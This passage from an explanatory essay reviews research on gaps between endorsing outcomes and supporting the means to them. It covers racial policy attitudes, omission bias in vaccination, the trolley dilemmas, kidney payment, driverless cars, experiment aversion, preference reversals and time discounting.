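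The principle-policy gap averaged 7.45 for white respondents, 6.40 for Hispanic respondents and 4.66 for black respondents. It was 8.02 for strong Republicans and 5.77 for strong Democrats. Together, the predictors, which included age, income, education, party, race and several racial attitudes, explained only 17% of the variation in the principle-policy gap and 9% of the variation in the principle-personal gap.

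These percentages somewhat understate how much the predictors matter. Answers to short scales contain a lot of noise, and subtracting one scale from another increases the proportion of noise. The published reliabilities imply that only about 56% of the variation in the principle-policy gap is real. The predictors therefore explain roughly 30% of the real variation (0.17 divided by 0.56), leaving most of it unexplained.

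The size of the gaps depends heavily on the scoring. On the personal scale, Rajasekar and colleagues gave 3 points for approving of a marriage, 1 for saying it would make no difference and 0 for disapproving. Someone who said "no difference" about all five groups would score 5, the median. Many people would call that answer unprejudiced, yet it gives anyone with an average principle score a gap of 7 points. On two of the policy questions, having no opinion scored 0, the same as opposition. Policy questions may also be harder to agree with than statements of principle, a possibility discussed in a later section.

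A small principle-policy gap doesn't necessarily mean that a person supports diversity, since someone who rejects both diversity and the policies has no gap. This may be why people who felt less threatened by other races had larger gaps. The prejudice index did not significantly predict the gap once the other factors were held constant.

### Prejudice or consistent conservatism?

The dispute over the gap between principle and policy is partly about how much America has changed. The National Research Council's *America Becoming* (2001) quotes Stephan and Abigail Thernstrom's view that "Progress is real and solid", and reports that researchers on racial attitudes were as divided as the commentators. If the near-universal support for the principle is sincere, opposition to the policies needs some explanation other than a wish to keep black people down. Those who doubt that the support is sincere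 see the same opposition as prejudice expressed in reasonable-sounding terms.

The Royal Gazette quotes Wodtke as saying that if intelligent white people really disliked intrusive government, "they should be opposed to those across the board". This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites limited government against programmes for black people but accepts similar programmes for others. It is less of a challenge to someone who believes the government should never favour people by race. That person has to oppose preferences for white people too, but can consistently support any amount of help for the poor.

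Neither side has a good explanation for everyone who shows the gap. Conservatism can't explain an average gap of 5.77 points among strong Democrats, and hostility to black people is an unlikely reason for a gap of 4.66 points among black Americans. Some of the gap these groups share may come from the scoring, and some from ordinary doubts about whether a policy is fair or will work. Prejudice, group interest and conservative principle might explain the difference of nearly 3 points between white and black respondents, and the experiments suggest that each explains part of it.

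## Moral objections to the act itself

Some opponents of affirmative action say that choosing people by race is wrong whatever it achieves. A person who holds an objection of this kind (S in the model) strongly enough can accept that a policy works and that its benefits exceed its costs, and still oppose it.

Polls rarely isolate moral objections to the act itself, so psychologists state the results of each option in the question. If respondents believe what they read and still choose the option with the worse results, they are probably objecting to the act.

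### Vaccines that save more children than they kill

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children. The researchers asked 53 undergraduates how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 the government should accept and still make the vaccine compulsory. The vaccine would save lives overall at any number up to 9, but 23% of the students would accept none, 57% gave a number from 1 to 8, and 9% gave 9 or more.

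Psychologists call this *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. These percentages probably overstate it, for two reasons. The answer that saves the most lives is near the top of the scale, so most careless answers would look like omission bias. Some students also thought the government had no right to compel anyone.

Comparing versions of the question gives better evidence. In one version, the children who would die from the vaccine were the same ones who would have died from the disease, so the vaccine killed no one who would otherwise have lived. The share who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%, although the number of deaths was the same.

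In a second experiment, with 24 usable responses, students considered vaccinating their own child. On average they would accept a death rate of 5.5 per 10,000 if side effects caused the deaths, but 7.1 if the vaccine sometimes failed and the children died of flu, even though any given death rate is the same risk to a vaccinated child whatever the cause. The averages were similar when students considered a law for all children, so they weren't just reluctant to impose a risk on other families.

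Many of the students who gave reasons mentioned responsibility. "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine", one wrote.

The size of the effect varies greatly between scenarios. In an earlier study that Ritov and Baron describe, people chose between a disease with a 20% chance of death and a treatment with a 15% chance. In just 13% of cases, they refused the treatment to avoid responsibility for causing deaths. At the other extreme, 40 students said how many flu deaths per 100,000 would persuade them to use a vaccine that killed 10. Their average answer was 2,584, though a few very high answers could have produced that average.

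Later studies have linked these answers to behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* describes research by DiBonaventura and Chapman, who asked adults to imagine a 10% chance of catching a disease. Many refused a vaccine that had a 9% chance or less of causing the same disease, and those who showed more omission bias were less likely to get a free flu vaccine. This is a correlation, and a general distrust of vaccines could explain both the answers and the behaviour.

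*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* reports that omission bias did not change how people perceived or remembered information about vaccines. This result fits an objection to the act of vaccinating better than a mistaken belief about its effects. But Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccination studies had shown either a preference for omissions or a bias. A later section covers research on omission bias in language models.

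### The switch and the footbridge

Philosophers have long discussed two cases in which the same number of people live and die but the acts differ. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

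In a large online study by Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007), about 85% of respondents thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about 12% thought it permissible to push the person. This difference is probably too large to be explained by a lower Δp, even if some people doubt that a body would stop a trolley.

Cushman (2013), a psychologist who also worked on the online study, reviewed experiments on what makes pushing seem worse. One factor is that people condemn a harmful act more when the person doing it uses their own physical strength against the victim.

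The other factor is whether the harm is a means or a side effect. On the footbridge, the victim's body stops the trolley, so the plan fails without them. On the side track, the five would be just as safe if the track were empty. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that this distinction matters morally. According to Cushman, this distinction seems to account for about half of the difference in people's judgments of the two cases.

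### Two ways to value an act

Psychologists often explained the footbridge case as a conflict between emotion and reason. Cushman considers this inadequate because preferring five lives to one also involves caring about something, and noticing that a person is being used as a tool involves some thought. He proposes that people value acts in two ways, a distinction he takes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward.

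The first way looks ahead to the results:

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a)·V(o)

Q(a) is the value of act a, P(o|a) is the chance that it leads to outcome o, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. The second way uses only past experience with the same kind of act:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward that just followed the act, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the stored value changes. In Cushman's example, an act with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, so its value rises to 1.5. The new value contains no record of what the reward was or why it came.

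Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing. If it looked ahead to the food, pressing would have little value, because it is no longer hungry, but the value it stored for pressing during training is still high.

Suppose a child pushes other children three times, and the tears and scolding that follow are worth −10 each time. If the stored value of pushing starts at 0 and α is 0.3, that value falls to −3, then −5.1, then about −6.6. The table applies this to the trolley cases, counting each death as −10.

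| Act | Value from foreseen results | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Push the person | −10 | −6.6 |
| Flip the switch | −10 | 0 |
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 |

Pushing is better than doing nothing by 40 on foreseen results but worse by 6.6 on stored value. The switch creates no such conflict, because flipping switches doesn't usually cause harm. Whether the person pushes also depends on how much weight each value gets. With these figures, the person would refuse only if stored value counted more than six times as heavily as foreseen results. Cushman's account explains why the footbridge feels harder than the switch, but it doesn't fix these weights in advance.

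On this account, the brain attaches learned values mainly to actions and much less to not acting, so doing nothing has a stored value of 0. This could help explain omission bias. Cushman explains the effect of using someone as a means in a similar way. The person pushing has to adopt the goal of harming someone as a step in the plan, and adopting that goal has usually led to bad results in the past.

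Some evidence suggests that people dislike harmful acts apart from their results. In one experiment, participants performed pretend acts such as shooting someone with a replica gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would be hurt. Watching someone else do the same things didn't have this effect.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguished dislike of acts from dislike of outcomes. As Cushman summarises their studies, they asked people how upset they would feel stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which looks harmful but isn't, and seeing a footballer break his leg, which is harm they didn't cause. People's answers about the stage knife strongly predicted whether they condemned sacrificing one person to save many, even when they judged the dilemmas two years later. Their answers about the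 injury predicted this weakly or not at all. The studies were correlational, so people with strict moral views may simply have been more upset by the stage knife.

### Putting a price on lives and kidneys

People can also object to weighing two things against each other. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues call the choice a *taboo trade-off* when one thing is sacred to people, such as a life, and the other is ordinary, such as money. They call it a *tragic trade-off* when both are sacred.

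In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking longer. So participants seemed to object to his weighing money against a boy's life, as well as to what he might choose.

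If people refuse to consider such a trade-off, no benefit should change their minds. Researchers can test this on a real policy, payment for kidneys. In 2018 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and paying donors was illegal almost everywhere except Iran. Economists call such a payment a *repugnant transaction*, an exchange that both parties want but other people think should not be allowed.

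Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 Americans to compare the existing US system with one that paid donors. Each person read about one of eight versions of the paid system, which differed in who paid, whether the payment was $30,000 or $100,000, and whether it was in cash. They then said whether they would support it at each of five transplant levels, ranging from the existing number to roughly double, which would meet all annual demand. Because the question specified the number of transplants, differences in support between the versions shouldn't come from doubts about whether payment would work.

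| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if all annual demand is met |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency | 64% | 77% |
| The patient | 49% | 63% |

Overall, a 10-percentage-point increase in transplants raised support by only about 2.6 points. Having the patient pay lowered support by about 15 points, which would take an increase in transplants of nearly 60 percentage points to offset. The amount of money and the form of payment made no significant difference. Respondents objected to payment by patients mainly because they thought it would distribute kidneys unfairly.

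These averages combine people who responded to the gain in transplants with people who didn't. About 21% opposed payment however many transplants it produced, and 46% supported it even with no gain. Another 18% opposed it at first but supported it when the gain was large enough. Macis, quoted in Ercolano (2019), described this group as thinking "I don't like giving compensation to kidney donors" but believing that saving many lives justifies it.

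The 21% who never changed their minds may hold the kind of sacred value Tetlock described. But some may have had a very large S that a greater gain would outweigh, or may not have believed the numbers.

Elias and colleagues then tested whether people would give up money for their views. They offered participants an extra dollar for letting the researchers donate a dollar to a foundation that favours wider compensation for donors. Of the people who always opposed payment, 21.4% agreed, compared with 42.9% of the rest. But more than half of the rest also refused, so refusing wasn't always a protest against payment.

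Cushman's account fits the kidney results less well than it fits the footbridge case. Few people have ever bought or sold an organ, or suffered for doing so. He allows that people can learn the value of an act from films or from what others tell them, which could explain a general disgust at selling organs. But paying a donor is much the same act whether the money comes from a patient or a public agency. Respondents' concern about fairness looks more like a judgment about who will get the kidneys.

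### Cars that people approve of but won't buy

When people endorse an outcome but oppose the means, what looks like a moral objection may be partly self-interest. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about driverless cars that cannot avoid killing someone. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

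But people didn't want to ride in such a car themselves, an example of a value-action gap. Another 259 people imagined themselves in a car with someone else, in some cases a relative, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale that went up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more people and 50 for one that would always protect them.

Their opposition to a law requiring such cars is an ends-means gap. In a survey of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths.

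Bonnefon and colleagues describe this as a *social dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated but each person is tempted not to. That explains why people wouldn't buy the car, but it doesn't fully explain why they opposed the law, since a law would stop everyone else from free-riding too. If you were equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the first scenario, your chance of dying would be 10 in 11 with a car that protects its passenger and 1 in 11 with a car that minimises deaths. A self-interested person should therefore want the law, unless they expect to be in the car far more often than in its path.

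The surveys may have encouraged that expectation by asking people to imagine themselves as passengers. Some people may also have thought it wrong for the state to require anyone's death. Respondents were less willing to legally require the sacrifice from human drivers than from self-driving cars, which suggests they objected to compelling a person.

### Comparing two acceptable policies

An objection to the means can also make it harder to learn which policy works. Suppose a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent infections, and could use either posters or badges. The simplest way to find out which works better is to assign posters or badges at random and compare infection rates.

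*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment comparing the two, even when they had no reason to prefer either.

*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses the principled objection that a randomised trial treats equal people unequally, for instance by giving money to only one of two equally poor households. But this objection can't fully explain why people disapprove of such trials, because Meyer and colleagues found the same disapproval when every option treated people unequally and at random.

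Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that most of the effect comes from how the answers were averaged. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is unacceptable to 30% of people, but choosing between the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody objects to the randomness itself.

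The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy each person likes least. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 studies, in which each participant had rated only one option, so they estimated this comparison by pairing participants. In seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less popular policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

They criticised the other two scenarios for changing more than the randomisation. For example, the hospital director has two ways to prevent deadly infections only in the experiment version, where he withholds one from some patients for no stated reason. Someone could object to withholding it without objecting to experiments.

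A better design has the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* and still found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. This answers the statistical criticism, but people may dislike something else that the description of an experiment reveals.

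Researchers then disputed whether the effect appears outside the original scenarios. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports that the effect appeared in a close replication of an original study but not in six studies that changed the scenario.

In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the six studies had changed many things at once, including the number of hospitals people judged and the number of questions about each. Some questions did show the effect, and long descriptions may have made participants less attentive. So aversion to experiments seems real in some scenarios, but nobody has shown how common it is.

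Officials may act on the belief that such objections are common. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce them gradually and study the results. The reasons included worry about public resistance to randomisation and politicians' wish to be seen acting.

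### Bias or moral principle?

Calling these objections a bias assumes that only results matter, an assumption many philosophers reject. *Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Sunstein's *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* gives the example of torture, which deontologists generally consider wrong even if it would produce information that saves lives.

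A deontologist who refuses to push the person off the bridge is coherent by the first section's test. They want the five to live and accept that pushing would save them, but they don't think saving the five justifies the act.

Ritov and Baron think the distinction between acting and not acting often has no moral basis. They ask readers to imagine a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone in that population would prefer you to act. They argue that philosophers who defend inaction appeal to intuitions about particular cases, even though the dispute is about whether those intuitions are correct.

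But Ritov and Baron rely on a moral intuition too, namely that you should do what everyone would have preferred before knowing who would die. Their argument also works less well in the footbridge case, where everyone's position is already known and the person you would push was in no danger. That person can complain that you used them to save other people.

A vaccinated child can't complain of being sacrificed for others, because the same child faces the risks of both the disease and the vaccine, and the vaccine lowers the total. A parent who refuses it leaves the child in greater danger to avoid causing a death. A deontologist can therefore refuse to push the person and still vaccinate their own child. Compulsory vaccination is harder to judge, because it may kill a child whose parents never agreed to the risk.

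Learning an objection doesn't make it mistaken, since people learn to value outcomes too. Cushman's account may seem to support the charge of bias because it suggests that an objection to pushing could persist when the usual reasons for it are absent, as the rat's lever-pressing did. Sunstein's title raises a similar possibility, that deontological rules are heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail.

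It is more useful to ask whether people would still defend the objection after thinking about what caused it. Many philosophers defend the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, but few would say that using your own muscles makes a killing much worse. If both factors affect people's judgments of the footbridge case, some of the resistance to pushing reflects a considered principle, but probably not all of it does.

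The same is true of omission bias. *Nudging Immunity* accepts that a preference for not acting isn't necessarily irrational and may survive careful reflection. But one of Ritov and Baron's students wrote that they would feel more responsible if their child died from the vaccine than from the flu, and added, "sounds strange, I know". A parent who refuses the vaccine for this reason while thinking it a bad one is closer to incoherence than someone who has considered the rule and accepts it.

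## Preference reversals across question formats and over time

People can oppose a means because of the costs, doubts and moral objections described in earlier sections. But they can also switch which of two options they prefer just because they are asked in a different way or at a different time. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

Standard theories of choice rule out preference reversals because they assume *procedure invariance*, which means that two valid ways of asking about a preference should produce the same ranking. If you prefer A to B, you should choose A when offered both, and you should also want more money to give up A than to give up B. Polls that find an ends-means gap rely on a similar assumption, because they often ask about the outcome in one format and the means in another.

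### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known reversals involve pairs of bets like this one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays. For the P bet, it is (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36. The two bets have almost the same expected value, so a person could reasonably prefer either. But many people choose the P bet and then put a higher price on the $ bet.

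In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with such pairs of bets. Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced every bet separately. The bets were imaginary in the first two experiments. In the third, 14 men played for real money, with a roulette wheel deciding the results, and made each decision three times so they could correct careless answers.

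| Experiment | Price people gave | Chose the P bet | Priced $ higher after choosing P | Priced P higher after choosing $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 people) | Lowest selling price | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| 2 (66 people) | Highest buying price | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| 3 (14 people, real money) | Lowest selling price | 57% | 56% | 11% |

Reversals in the expected direction were far more common than the opposite kind, especially when people gave selling prices. In the first experiment, the average selling price of a $ bet was $3.56 above its expected value, while the average for a P bet was 7 cents below. Buying prices for the $ bets were much lower, which made reversals less likely.

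Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but don't adjust enough. A $16 prize therefore raises the price they set even though the bet usually loses. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets with varying wins and losses, supports this explanation. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, compared with 34% when the P bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. More people priced the $ bet above the P bet when its prize was larger relative to the P bet's (r = 0.55), but the number who chose it hardly changed.

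Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing a bet. In an interview transcript from the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student who had chosen the P bet over the $ bet but finally priced the P bet at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. He should be willing to buy the $ bet for 550, swap it for the P bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would own neither bet and have 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

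The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the losing trades, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. One man explained that he had looked at the chances when choosing and at the size of the prize when pricing.

### Two economists try to remove the effect

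Preference reversals might be poor evidence about real economic decisions if people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. David Grether and Charles Plott therefore ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as they put it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They considered many possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, indifference between the bets, and participants' suspicion of experimenters who were psychologists.

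Preference reversals persisted when people played for real money. People who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time when the bets were hypothetical and 70% of the time when the money was real. But the real-money group chose the P bet less often, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all answers in both groups. There is therefore little reason to think that real money made the effect worse.

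Experience with gambling didn't remove the reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their work in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers playing for real money showed the same reversals, even for bets that lose money on average.

These experiments didn't establish which part of the procedure caused the reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished the possible causes by adding a sure payment. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The researchers can then ask them to choose between each bet and $5 in cash.

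If the prices are accurate, this person will take the $ bet over the cash and the cash over the P bet. Their choices are then circular, because they also prefer the P bet to the $ bet. But if they take the cash over the $ bet, their $6 price for that bet was higher than their own choices imply. Only about 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $ bet alone, and the rest came from underpricing the P bet or from both mistakes.

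Tversky and colleagues called the underlying cause *scale compatibility*. People give more weight to a feature when they answer in the same units, so a prize in dollars counts for more when they state a price in dollars. If so, the effect should extend beyond bets. The researchers also asked people to choose between delayed payments and to price them, using pairs such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

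A similar reversal occurs with public goods. Julie Irwin and colleagues (1993), in *Preference Reversals and the Measurement of Environmental Values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer products. People tended to favour cleaner air when choosing, but the products did relatively better when people stated prices. A government that asked people what they would pay for clean air could therefore conclude that they cared less about it than their choices suggest.

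### Constructed preferences or noisy answers?

Many psychologists conclude from these results that people often don't have a ranking in mind before someone asks, but construct one while answering, influenced by the question. Others argue that people have stable preferences but make random errors when they report them. The second view would be better for pollsters, because they can reduce random error by asking more questions.

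Random error can produce reversals that mostly go one way. Suppose 100 people all prefer the P bet and their preferences don't change. They choose it 90% of the time, but pricing is harder, so they price it higher only 60% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, 36 people will choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher (90% × 40%), while 6 will do the reverse (10% × 60%).

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea in 1971. They assumed that the same proportion of people truly preferred the P bet in both tasks, and that everyone had the same error rates. No proportion between 0 and 1 could reproduce the results of any of their experiments, so they rejected random error as the sole cause.

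But people may differ in how often they make each kind of error. The hypothetical groups below illustrate the possible effects of such differences.

| True preference | Share of people | Choose the P bet | Price the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| $ bet | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Everyone | 100% | 57% | 30% |

With independent errors, 33% of these people would choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, and 6% would do the reverse. In the real-money experiment, the figures were 32% and 5%. Stable preferences can therefore fit the data, but only if people who prefer the P bet rarely err when choosing but often err when pricing, and people who prefer the $ bet do the opposite. That pattern of errors is suspicious, and it seems simpler to suppose that both groups overprice the $ bet.

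In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out what random error can and can't explain. They assume that each person has a stable value for a bet and that errors are equally likely to fall above or below it. Someone who prefers the safer option should then favour it at least half the time, both when choosing between the options and when stating a value for each. The two rates don't have to match, although most earlier researchers had tested whether they did.

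They applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more in which the same people had made choices and stated values. In 70% to 80% of the experiments, people appeared more cautious when choosing than when stating a value, as in the classic reversal. But even under their strictest assumptions, the researchers could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the later ones.

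Preferences may still be unstable in the other experiments, because a test that allows many combinations of answers will miss many real reversals, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a more sensitive test on the people who had done both tasks. This test assumed that preferences and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and it rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data.

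The direction of these violations was unexpected. In about half of the groups, people were more cautious when choosing, and in the other half they were more cautious when stating a value. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a bet that had two possible results, while stated values tended to be more cautious when the bet had three. So the format seems to matter, but not always in the way the classic experiments suggest. The rejections could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

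Repeated answers from the same person would help settle whether noise explains the reversals. Under the noise account, someone who prefers the P bet will price the $ bet higher at most half the time, and someone who prefers the $ bet will choose the P bet at most half the time. If errors are independent, nobody should have more than a 1 in 2 chance of the classic reversal, or a 1 in 8 chance of showing it three times in a row. The student in the interview transcript showed it three times in a row, but he is one person, and the experimenters had reminded him of his earlier answers.

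Noisy judgment and preference construction can also jointly produce reversals. In *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015), people took significantly longer over choices that led to reversals, as would be expected if reversals were most common when the two bets seemed about equally good. The researchers explain their results by combining noisy judgments with overpricing of the long shot. Collins and James (2015) also attribute reversals to both the form of the question and partly random choice.

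### One at a time or side by side

Reversals can occur even when every answer is a price. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

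Random error is a poor explanation for this result. Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low mostly cancel out in an average, so they shouldn't change which dictionary gets the higher average price.

Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call these two situations *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*. According to their *evaluability hypothesis*, some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. When people see both dictionaries together, they can easily judge the number of entries and give it more weight.

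Separate evaluation can even lead people to value a larger set of goods less than a smaller one. In experiments by Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set that contained the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. The ranking reversed when people saw both sets.

Preferences between politicians can also reverse. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives an example from Sunstein of two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to rate the second higher when they judge each candidate alone, but prefer the first when they compare the two. A voter can easily judge a conviction, but may not know whether 1,000 jobs is a good result.

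Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. Joint evaluation gives people more information, which probably makes it better for judging the dinnerware. But a comparison can also make people focus too much on whatever differs between the options. Someone comparing two televisions in a shop may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture that they would never notice at home.

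Polls on policy use both formats. In the YouGov survey discussed earlier, most people who supported net zero when judging it on its own put household bills first when they had to compare the two. They needn't have changed their minds about net zero, because the first question asked whether they wanted it and the second asked how much they wanted it compared with something else, as the budget questions did for public spending.

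### Costs now and benefits later

A preference can also reverse because time passes. Many policies impose a cost soon and bring a benefit years later, and people usually give less weight to things that are further away. Economists call this *discounting*. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the present value of a future amount is

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay in years, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. V here is the present value of either a cost or a benefit, whereas in the first section it was only the value of the outcome. Suppose k is 0.5 per year, and a policy costs someone 30 on the day it starts and brings a benefit of 100 ten years later.

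| When the person considers the policy | Present value of the cost | Present value of the benefit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before it starts | 5.0 | 9.1 | Supports |
| 3 years before | 12.0 | 13.3 | Supports |
| 2 years before | 15.0 | 14.3 | Opposes |
| The day it starts | 30.0 | 16.7 | Opposes |

Ten years before the policy starts, its cost is 10 years away and its benefit is 20 years away, so the person discounts both heavily. As the starting date approaches, the discounted cost grows much faster than the discounted benefit. The person switches from support to opposition about 2.3 years before the policy starts, without learning anything new about it.

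The switch depends on the shape of the discount curve. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* also gives the formula for *exponential discounting*, V = Ae^(−kD). Under this formula, delaying the policy by ten years multiplies its cost and its benefit by the same fraction. Whichever was larger stays larger, so a person who supports the policy ten years ahead will still support it on the day it takes effect.

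The example also assumes that people discount costs as steeply as benefits. In many experiments, people discount losses less steeply than gains. If k were 0.1 for the cost and still 0.5 for the benefit, then ten years ahead the cost would be worth 15 and the benefit 9.1, and the person would oppose the policy at every date. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether delay makes a policy more popular.

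### Support for policies that start later

Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, distinguish a "want" self, which cares about immediate feelings, from a "should" self, which cares about long-term interests. They predicted that people would more often choose what they thought they should if the choice took effect in the distant future, and tested this in four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement. They call this effect *future lock-in* because people can commit themselves before the temptation arrives.

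Overcoming Bias' *Beware Commitment* quotes the design of the policy experiment. Participants rated how much they thought they should support several programmes, including one on gas prices, and how much they wanted to. Half then read that the programmes would start as soon as possible, and half that they would start later, for example in two years. Support was higher for the later start.

This fits the discounting example, but a later start can also make a policy cheaper for people. Someone with two years' notice of higher fuel prices can buy a more efficient car or move closer to work, and so reasonably expect to pay less. They may also doubt that the policy will ever start. In either case, more support for the later version wouldn't be a preference reversal, because the two versions would differ in more than time.

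In another experiment described in the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *To Think More Ethically, Stay Focused on the Future*, everyone read about an environmental policy with some costs for consumers, but one description drew attention to the present and the other to the future. People who focused on the future were more likely to support the policy. Extra time to prepare can't explain this difference, but dwelling on the future may have made the environmental benefit seem larger or more certain.

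Comparing two groups also doesn't show that anyone changes their mind as a policy approaches. Researchers would have to ask the same people several times to show that. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman came closer in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, which followed customers of an online grocer. The same customer spent less when ordering further ahead, and a larger share of the order went on things like vegetables rather than ice cream. But customers picked their own delivery times, so the difference may reflect why they were ordering, such as for a party the next day.

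Donors seem to respond to delay in a similar way. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing* describes research by Anna Breman in which regular donors to a charity increased their donations more when the increase would start later. These donors were committing their own money, so the effect isn't limited to stated opinions.

Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that offering people a choice between saving now and saving later can reduce saving. UCLA Anderson Review describes their field experiment with more than 5,000 university employees who weren't saving in their retirement plan. Some were offered the chance to start saving immediately, and others could choose between starting immediately and starting within the next several months. The result is surprising because, as the researchers note, immediate costs weigh heavily on people and committing in advance makes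 those costs less unpleasant.

Their explanation is that when "now" and "later" are offered together, people infer that saving isn't urgent. The American Marketing Association's *A Better Way to Provide Precommitment Offers* (2024) recommends offering "now" first, then "later". A government that delays a climate policy to make its costs easier to accept could likewise suggest that the problem can wait. In the first section's terms, the delay would lower C but might also lower V.

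### Thinking about why, then about how

In discounting, everything counts for less the further away it is in time. In *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions* (1998), Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed that distance also changes what people think about. They argued that people think mostly about a distant event's *desirability*, or how good the result would be, and think more about its *feasibility*, or how easily they could bring it about, as the event approaches.

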